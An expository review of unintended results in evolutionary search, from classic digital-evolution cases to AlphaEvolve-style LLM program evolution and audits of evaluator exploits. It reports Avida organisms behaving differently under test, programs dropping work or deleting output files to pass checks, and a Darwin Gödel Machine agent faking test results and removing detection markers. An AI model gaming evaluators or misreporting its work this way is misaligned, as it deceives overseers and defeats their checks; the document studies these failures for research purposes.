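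*TerraLingua* raises a more general objection to judges of this kind. When a model's verdicts decide what the search explores next, it becomes hard to tell what the system would have produced by itself. The verdicts can also narrow what emerges. This is a reasonable worry for scientists studying open-endedness, though an engineer who wants useful tasks may welcome the steering. The paper argues this but does not measure it, so it remains unclear whether a model's judgment can sustain novelty over a long search. An experiment could compare the judge with a control that accepts the same share of proposals at random, then ask people who don't know which run is which to rate the latest tasks from both.

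## Case reports from digital evolution before language models

Much of what researchers know about unintended results comes from projects that had another purpose and went wrong, rather than from mazes and obstacle courses designed to test an idea about search. They told these stories at conferences but seldom published them. Lehman and colleagues gathered some by writing to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution, which is any evolutionary process that runs in a computer. They chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions, and the people who had sent them became co-authors.

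The collection has four groups: fitness functions that missed the goal, bugs that the search exposed, valid solutions that exceeded researchers' expectations, and resemblances to biology. Sorting the cases by cause is more useful for explaining unintended behaviour. The measure may be wrong, the simulator or other software may be faulty, or the test may differ from the conditions of use. A few cases have none of these causes.

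### Rewarding the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, each with a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that controlled the joints. The body and network evolved together. Sims wanted creatures that walked or crawled, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some turned a somersault on landing, which carried them farther.

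This exploit did not depend on a bug in the physics. When a stiff pole topples, its midpoint moves sideways by about half the pole's height, so a creature twice as tall scores about twice as much. Every small increase in height raises the score immediately, whereas a leg is of little use until the joint and its controller work together. Sims prevented the exploit by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

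Selection can exploit a corrected measure too. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and at first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, since a tower's lowest block never leaves the floor. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as well. They were very tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The scores alone looked like a great success, and Krcah saw the problem only when he watched the creatures move.

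Software tests can leave the same kind of gap. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and its fitness function counts the tests that a candidate passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes another case from the start of the project. A small web server had a security hole in the feature that accepts data from users. The team supplied five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching the home page, and GenProg removed the whole feature. With a sixth test, it produced a high-quality repair.

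Deleting code may take a single edit, while a proper repair may take several, so a search will often reach the deletion first. For any test, Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. GenProg still has value despite these episodes. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) value it mainly as proof that a computer can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

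### Bugs in the simulator and other software

Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the rate of change as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

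A weight bobbing on a spring is a simple example of how such errors create energy. In the most basic version of Euler's method, each step multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²

where *ω* is the rate of oscillation and Δ*t* is the length of a step. If *ω*Δ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% in a hundred steps. At ten times the rate of oscillation, it grows by 170%. A real spring would gain nothing.

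Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. A robot's size therefore determined how accurately the simulator tested it. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

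Opponents can be part of the evaluator too. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that chose its squares with an exponential function so that it could cover a wide range of coordinates. An exponential function turns an input of 5 into 148 and an input of 14 into about 1.2 million, so a modest change in the network can put a move extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, and a board with a million rows and a million columns has a trillion squares. They ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match, although the network had no information about memory or crashes.

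When the candidates are programs, they can also alter the evaluator's files. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, so the comparison gave full marks to it and all its peers. The deletion gave that program no advantage over the others, but it ruined the run without having to spread, because the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

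Weimer also lists candidates that slept forever, which kept them under a limit on processor use. Others shut down the shell that had started them, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam.

### Tests that differ from use

A test can have a feature that the intended use lacks, even when the measure and the software are both sound. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. In every generation they changed which objects were edible, so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. Yet some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could be right every time by reversing its most recent result. Randomising the order fixed the problem.

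Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a physical chip whose connections software can rearrange. He selected for circuits that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he switched off elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. These elements seem to have influenced the others through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

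Lehman and colleagues count the circuit as a valid solution, and it did work on the chip it evolved on. The design fails only when used on other chips or in a warmer room. Thompson tested his candidates on one chip in one laboratory, so selection did not favour circuits that would work elsewhere.

### The Avida organisms that stopped replicating under test

The case with the widest implications comes from Avida, the system in which programs copy themselves and gain processor time by performing calculations. Charles Ofria wanted to study how these digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from also replicating faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria had expected, but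 later began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers and to replicate faster than their ancestors everywhere else. Zimmer (2005), who wrote about Ofria's laboratory for *Discover*, reported instead that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, in which case they would have lost only the reward for calculating. Either behaviour would have let them pass the test.

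Ofria described the organisms as playing dead, but their behaviour can be explained without assuming that they planned it. The table uses invented replication rates, with the original parent's rate set to 1.

| Mutant | Rate in the test | Rate outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster everywhere | 1.2 | 1.2 | The system deletes it |
| Stops in the test, otherwise unchanged | 0 | 1 | It survives with no advantage |
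| Stops in the test, faster outside | 0 | 1.2 | It survives and spreads |

With an advantage of 20% per generation, the last type would grow from one organism in a thousand to about 90% of the population in 50 generations. It needs only code that behaves differently when certain numbers arrive, without any representation of Ofria, the test or deletion.

Lehman and colleagues don't give the sequence of mutations, but a plausible route has two steps. First, a mutation arises that stops replication in response to the test's numbers. It has no effect outside the test, so it can persist by chance. Second, an organism with this mutation produces a child that replicates faster. The system compared each mutant with its parent, but both score zero in the test because the child inherits the stopping response. The test can therefore no longer detect improvements in that lineage.

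Ofria had selected against faster replication in the test, while natural selection still favoured it everywhere else. The more reliably the system deleted organisms that replicated faster in the test, the larger the share of surviving improvements that didn't show up there. The same could happen with any screening that removes a trait only where it is visible, if the trait is beneficial elsewhere and can vary with the surroundings.

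He first gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the ordinary one, so that organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time, at random, so they could pass the test without detecting it. One that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and could still benefit from the calculation afterwards.

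In the end, Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because it no longer relied on a separate test. But it requires the experimenter to monitor every organism continuously, which is easy in Avida and much harder for a system in use.

### More cases, and some that are hard to sort

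The same causes account for several shorter cases in the collection.

| What researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practical lens system | Performance under a formal specification | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with a lens over 20 metres thick | The measure left out size |
| A realistic picture of underground rock | A standard criterion for how echoes align | Chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks | The measure left out what geologists know |
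| A new low-energy form of carbon | Energy according to a physics model | All the atoms at a single point | Faulty model |
| Software that brakes a landing aircraft smoothly | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero | Faulty simulator |
| Good play in the Atari game Q*bert | Points | A sequence of moves that kept earning points without reaching the next level | Bug in the game |

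Some cases fit more than one cause. In the tic-tac-toe contest, one could blame the opponents' handling of memory or the rule that counts a crash as a loss. Exploiting the Q*bert bug raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million, and it would work just as well after testing because the bug is in the game itself. Sorting cases by cause is still useful because it suggests whether to change the measure, repair the software or test under more realistic conditions.

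Some surprises result from a mistaken belief about what a system can do. One team used MAP-Elites to explore how a robot arm could move a small box, then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box, but the search found ways to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers open, after which the gripper held it firmly. The score and the physics were both correct, but the researchers had removed one way of grasping and wrongly assumed that there was no other.

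### Traits that spread through copying

A trait can also spread because it makes mutation less likely to harm a candidate's offspring. In early genetic programming, evolved computer programs kept growing until they took too long to run, and they were full of code that did nothing. Most random changes to working code do damage, but changes to useless code usually don't. In a program with only 20 lines, all of them working, a change to any line hits working code. If the program also has 80 useless lines, only one change in five does. Programs with more useless code therefore have more undamaged offspring, even though that code adds nothing to their own scores.

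The same pressure can stop a search. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, they expected better results, but the rate fell to zero. Since most mutations are harmful, this was an advantage in the short run, but it removed the variation needed for later improvement.

A trait that selection would otherwise remove can persist if it is linked to another trait. In a system called Aevol, digital organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. Researchers first kept this fitness penalty low so that secretion would evolve, and then raised it. Most populations quickly lost all their secretion genes, but some consistently kept them, even when the team repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with essential metabolic genes, so a mutation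 that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism as well. This is an extreme example of correlated traits, and a harmful behaviour could survive a penalty in the same way if its code were also needed for an essential function.

### What case reports can show

A single reliable case can refute the claim that something can't happen. The tic-tac-toe network, for example, shows that a search can exploit a flaw in other programs without information about it. The accounts in the collection are first-hand, and many trace the behaviour to a specific line of code or physical effect. Some cases are also on film. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a video of outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

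Repairs also provide evidence about causes. If closing a suspected gap makes the behaviour disappear, as it did with the alternating food and poison, the gap was probably the cause. The Avida case is informative partly because the first repair did not fully work. The original organisms relied on the fixed inputs to pass the test, but removing those inputs exposed a second way to pass.

It is much harder to say how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution, and their judgment deserves some weight because the accounts represent the work of over 50 researchers. But nobody knows how many experiments the 90 submissions were drawn from. It could have been a few hundred or many thousands. The organisers had also asked for surprising stories, and they chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Many of the 32 accounts in it don't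 describe failures. In one, a six-legged robot walked on its elbows when the search was for a gait in which no foot touched the ground.

Publishing habits bias the record in the other direction, because researchers tend to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. For the story of the deleted files, Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), by GenProg's developers Schulte, Forrest and Weimer. They explain that they ran candidates in a virtual machine to protect the host computer, and warn that repairs could damage behaviour that no test checks, though they had not found this to be a problem in practice. They don't mention the deleted files, which Weimer described in his talk three years later.

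Exploits that nobody noticed are missing from these reports altogether. Robert Feldt, who evolved the aircraft brakes, became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, when he had expected the problem to take many generations. An exploit that raised the score by 3% and looked normal on screen might well have passed for a genuine improvement. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, but a survey would miss the same cases. Choosing a set of runs in advance and inspecting the winning candidate in each, whatever its score, would give a better estimate.

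## Programs evolved by language models: how they work and what they gain

In most of those older cases, the candidates changed at random. A language model can now write the changes, and such searches have produced new mathematical constructions and faster software. A good result doesn't show that the evolutionary search was responsible, because the same model might have written an equally good program from scratch if asked enough times.

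### A language model as the mutation operator

Random edits rarely improve a program. Suppose an improvement needs ten particular characters in a particular place, and each could be any of 100 symbols. Typing at random there would produce them about once in 10^20 attempts, whereas a language model trained on a lot of code might write them in its first few. Programmers used to improve on random edits with handwritten mutation rules, which *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes as hard to design. The Google DeepMind system presented in that paper, also called AlphaEvolve, uses language models to write the edits instead. *Evolution through Large Models*, by Joel Lehman and others, had already used a language model in this way to evolve programs that control simulated robots.

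A language model's edits to programs are informed, but biased towards what the model tends to write. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) treats this bias as a property of the search, and finds that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at improving programs.

The prompt can change the bias. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry that satisfy a condition about lines. In a plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about *q*^1.5 points. AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of *q* log *q*. The team then repeated the experiment and added to the prompt that *q*^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant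 fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. The fitness function was the same, so the improvement probably came from better mutations.

A weaker model can be better value than a stronger one. On a problem about autocorrelation, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. However, it couldn't find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Runs that mixed models sometimes did better than runs with only the strongest model, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

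### One AlphaEvolve cycle

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent from its program database, along with several other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions about the problem.
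3. A language model replies with an edit, usually as pairs of code segments, one to find in the parent and one to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, which creates the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it, often on small tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
6. The database stores the child with its scores and output.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the current version, which is 86.2% accurate, and an earlier one that is 79.6% accurate. The language model generates edits that add three network blocks and a training method that discourages large weights. Everything outside the replaced segments stays the same in the child program.

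The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, subpopulations that evolve mostly separately. Since a prompt contains several programs, a single edit can combine ideas from more than one of them, as in recombination. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts, so part of the mutation operator is under selection too.

For most of the mathematical problems, each evolving program is a search method rather than a direct description of a solution. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it writes can test millions of candidates cheaply. Because solutions are passed from one program to the next outside the code, a late program may score well largely because it started from a good solution. Over a run, the most successful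 methods tend to shift from those that make big improvements to those that fine-tune.

### FunSearch, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2025) dates to 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. It found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language and usually needs only thousands of samples. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now documents it as a product.

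AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so other teams have built open versions. OpenEvolve reproduces the general loop, with islands and an archive. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer samples. According to *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), it does this with a complex rule for choosing parents, prompts that contain several parents, and a filter that rejects proposals that aren't novel enough. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a third open system, which, with matched budgets, did better than both on six of nine problems.

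### Results and their baselines

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. A search program evolved by AlphaEvolve found the new method, which also works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues list improvements for 14 matrix sizes in all. For some others, such as 3 × 3, AlphaEvolve only matched the record. The evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed method to a whole or half number, so that a method with small numerical errors would not be accepted as a solution.

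AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős about the overlap between a function and its complement, where lower is better, it improved the record from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The engineering results have stronger baselines, because AlphaEvolve had to beat software already in use. It evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a simulator as the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured it again after deployment. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The measurement after deployment is the strongest evidence, because a flaw in the simulator could not have produced it. Another evolved rule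 made an important piece of code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

Georgiev and colleagues then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most, improved it on several and fell short on others. One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller sets than those in the literature, for infinitely many primes. Another system wrote a proof, and a third turned it into a form that a computer could check. For three-dimensional Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was complicated and not the best possible, but it helped the mathematicians find a simpler one that improved on the literature. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to try, but is probably the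 wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

They also found that the choice of verifier, their term for the evaluator, strongly affected the results. If a verifier checks that a function is positive at only a finite set of points, for example, the search can exploit the gaps between them. Other verifiers steered the search towards trivial solutions. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions, so the setup time probably leaves out some of the work of finding a good fitness function.

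OpenEvolve has produced new mathematics too. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used it to fill grids with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. For three grid sizes, it reached a known upper limit, which settles the exact answer. Each size cost $15 to $30. They also give grids for 41 other sizes but know of no earlier ones to compare them with. OpenEvolve found the best answer for only four of the seven sizes where it was already known, so some of the 41 grids can probably be improved.

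### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

To measure what evolution adds, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the language model the same initial program. Averaged over three runs, it did clearly worse than the full system on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). This is decent evidence that evolution helps on those two problems, but both are among AlphaEvolve's successes, so the benefit may not be typical.

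Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, made a much larger comparison. They replayed the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each of three methods on each of five tasks. Every run used GPT-5 mini and had 200 iterations. The methods were OpenEvolve; AdaEvolve, which is adaptive; and EvoX, which is designed to adapt its own search strategy during a run (*EvoX*, 2026). For independent sampling, they drew 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

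Earlier comparisons had usually given evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of candidate programs. Oved and colleagues instead counted tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. A candidate used about 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while an independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary candidates used more mainly because their prompts include the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. On average, one evolutionary candidate used as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples.

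They then calculated the expected best score on each side for the same number of tokens, splitting evolution's budget across whatever number of runs worked best. The table shows evolution's advantage after they removed evaluator exploits, as a range over the three methods.

| Task | Advantage with equal numbers of candidates | Advantage with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn: spread points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
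| Cloudcast: plan a cheap data broadcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM: schedule requests to language models | 0% | 0% |

With the same number of tokens, evolution gained 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and 23% to 28% on the three Heilbronn pairs. Oved and colleagues suggest that on Heilbronn, unlike the other tasks, repeated edits to a good program keep improving it.

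They conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of counting candidates instead of tokens. Their figures only partly support this. With the exploits removed, the advantage is already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs at equal numbers of candidates. Switching to equal numbers of tokens raises this to 12 pairs and lowers the average advantage from 9% to 7%. Counting tokens therefore corrects a real unfairness, but removing a single exploit changed the results far more.

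A gain of a few percent can also be large. The usual circle-packing problem is to fit 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and good solutions score about 2.63. A 4% advantage there is about 0.1, while AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by 0.0018. For someone trying to set a record, the evolved programs in this test were much better than the sampled ones.

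Oved and colleagues add that their comparison favours sampling. They had only 8,000 samples per task, so they had to stop the comparison at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of the tokens they had recorded for evolution. At that point the evolved programs were still improving, while doubling the number of samples raised the best sampled score by 0% to 3.6%. They therefore treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds.

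The margins also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution gained 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, much as before. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gained 6% to 59% on the three scheduling and broadcast tasks, where it had gained at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. The small gains on those three tasks are therefore mostly specific to GPT-5 mini.

### Three transactions out of 300

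Before the audit, the largest advantage in the study was AdaEvolve's on transaction scheduling, where its best program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper, explain how. The program has to put 100 transactions in order for each of three workloads, and its score is

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

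The evaluator checked that each schedule ordered its transactions validly, but not that it included all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and dropped the other 99, for a total time of 46 and a score of 21,277. The best program that scheduled all 300 transactions had a total time of 227 and a score of 4,386.

The flaw in OpenEvolve's best program was harder to spot. The program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, and it scored 4,973. That is 13% above the best legitimate score, so the program could easily have been mistaken for a better scheduler.

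Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted the transactions. When only complete schedules were allowed, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. In three of the 120 runs on this task, the best program was an exploit, and exploits had filled the whole upper part of the archive. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had that exploit's score.

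Independent sampling has no archive to fill. The fivefold ratio also implies that the best independent sample scored about 4,200, so it probably didn't use the exploit. This fits the idea that evolution can reach exploits that sampling misses, but one exploit is too little evidence that it generally does. Runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same evaluator produced no such exploit, and all 118 winning programs that Oved and colleagues checked scheduled every transaction.

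A typical study would probably have missed the problem, because researchers often run a method only once and seldom more than three times. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of the exploit, so a random sample of three runs would have had about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. Yet those two runs put AdaEvolve first in the ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, it has the highest average score per run on this task, at 4,766. If both exploit runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both rivals' averages.

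The audit found faults in two other evaluators:

- The Cloudcast evaluator worked out the cost of a broadcast from network data that the program itself had submitted. One program submitted false data and had the best score of any EvoX run. Running it again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it.
- In PRISM, 22 of 120 runs had as their top candidate a program that failed to serve most requests, in one case serving only 2% of them. The logs recorded this, so Oved and colleagues could exclude such programs before comparing scores.

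The evaluators for the circle packing and Heilbronn tasks check the finished construction directly, and the audit found no exploits in those tasks. For the other tasks, Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completed, as a single number. Having that number would have made most of the re-runs unnecessary.

Even without exploits, a few runs are a poor basis for ranking methods. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run but the highest expected score for the best of 40 runs.

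### How much of the machinery matters

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. The simpler methods were independent sampling and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Its programs inherit from earlier ones, but selection removes only those that fail to run, so sequential sampling is fairly close to a neutral control.

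The table shows five of the nine problems. AlphaEvolve's figures are for reference only, because its budget was probably much larger.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Erdős overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
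| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these differences may be luck.

On the Heilbronn problem, sequential sampling scored 9% higher than independent sampling. This agrees with Oved and colleagues' finding that building on earlier programs helps on Heilbronn. It suggests that much of the gain may come from inheritance rather than from choosing the highest scorers, although a result on a single problem is weak evidence for that.

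Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search. They rewrote the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis, so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's over the earlier record of 0.3523. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

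Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design programs that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The search scored each design on only three noisy evaluations. When they evaluated the winning designs ten more times, the scores dropped, because the search had partly selected for lucky scores. ShinkaEvolve was no better than independent sampling here, and both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

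Beck and colleagues kept selection but dropped the archive. Their method, Hill Sampling, asks a language model for 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, replaces that program with the best edited version if it is at least as good, and repeats. This is truncation selection with a single survivor. It slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on circle packing (2.63598 against 2.63586) and on the Erdős problem, but fell short on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. On circle packing it also did better than repeatedly editing the original program, so selection helped there. At least on these problems, the study is evidence against the need for archives and measures to protect diversity, but not against evolution itself.

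Beating a weak record is also poor evidence that a search works well. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, found for $27.72. His log shows that the simple starting program had already beaten all ten old records before the language model made any edits, and that the edits then raised the total score by about 1%. Several of the old records can't have taken much work. Those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were lower than the one for 101, although adding a few tiny circles to the gaps in a 101-circle packing gives a higher sum.

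## Case reports from programs evolved by language models, and the checks tried

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In most of these searches, the language model that writes the changes is separate from the programs it changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) evolves coding agents that write their own successors. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can write such a proof for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead.

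The search began with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. The language model inside it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a parent from the archive, with a chance that depends on the parent's score and on how many working children it already has.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test and proposes one new feature.
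3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, more of them. The strongest agents attempt up to 200.
5. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, while the original solved 20%. A separate search raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were fairly ordinary engineering. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file, and others made it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt.

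Zhang and colleagues compared this with two reduced versions. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never got to work on their successors. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The version without an archive also had no selection by score, because the latest working agent became the next parent however badly it had done, so its failure doesn't show how much the archive matters compared with choosing better parents. There is some other evidence for the archive, because the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents, and a search that kept only its best agent would have discarded them. But the comparisons seem to rest on one run of each version, so luck may account for part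 of the difference.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, without calling any tool, when its input grew very long. In one log, the agent reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated such invented results as proof that its changes worked.

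The team then ran a separate search for agents that didn't invent tool calls. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model with many such logs in its input tends to copy their format, so when it invents a tool call, its own text includes the markers. The evaluator searched the model's text for them. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for inventing no calls and a second if it also used tools throughout.

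The search produced two agents of interest in 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting an invented tool call from the output. The model still invents the call, but deleting it could keep the false result from misleading the agent later.

The other agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the evaluator found none, but the model kept inventing tool calls. The evaluator did not check that every real tool call left a marker. Making one real call and looking for its marker would have exposed the change.

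Sakana AI describes this as sabotage of the detection function, which may imply more intent than the evidence supports. According to a comment in the edited code, the change replaces text markers with a structured format, and the edit does record tool calls in a new layout. A programmer tidying up the log could have made the same edit. The model may have been trying to defeat the check, or it may have ignored an instruction while reorganising code. Selection would favour the edit equally in either case.

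The team had hidden the checking code from the agents. It found that exploits were more frequent when the code was visible, but the team gives no figures. Hiding the code didn't protect the markers, which were in the agent's own files. Sakana AI says the exploit was easy to find because the archive stores every change an agent has made, though somebody still has to read those changes.

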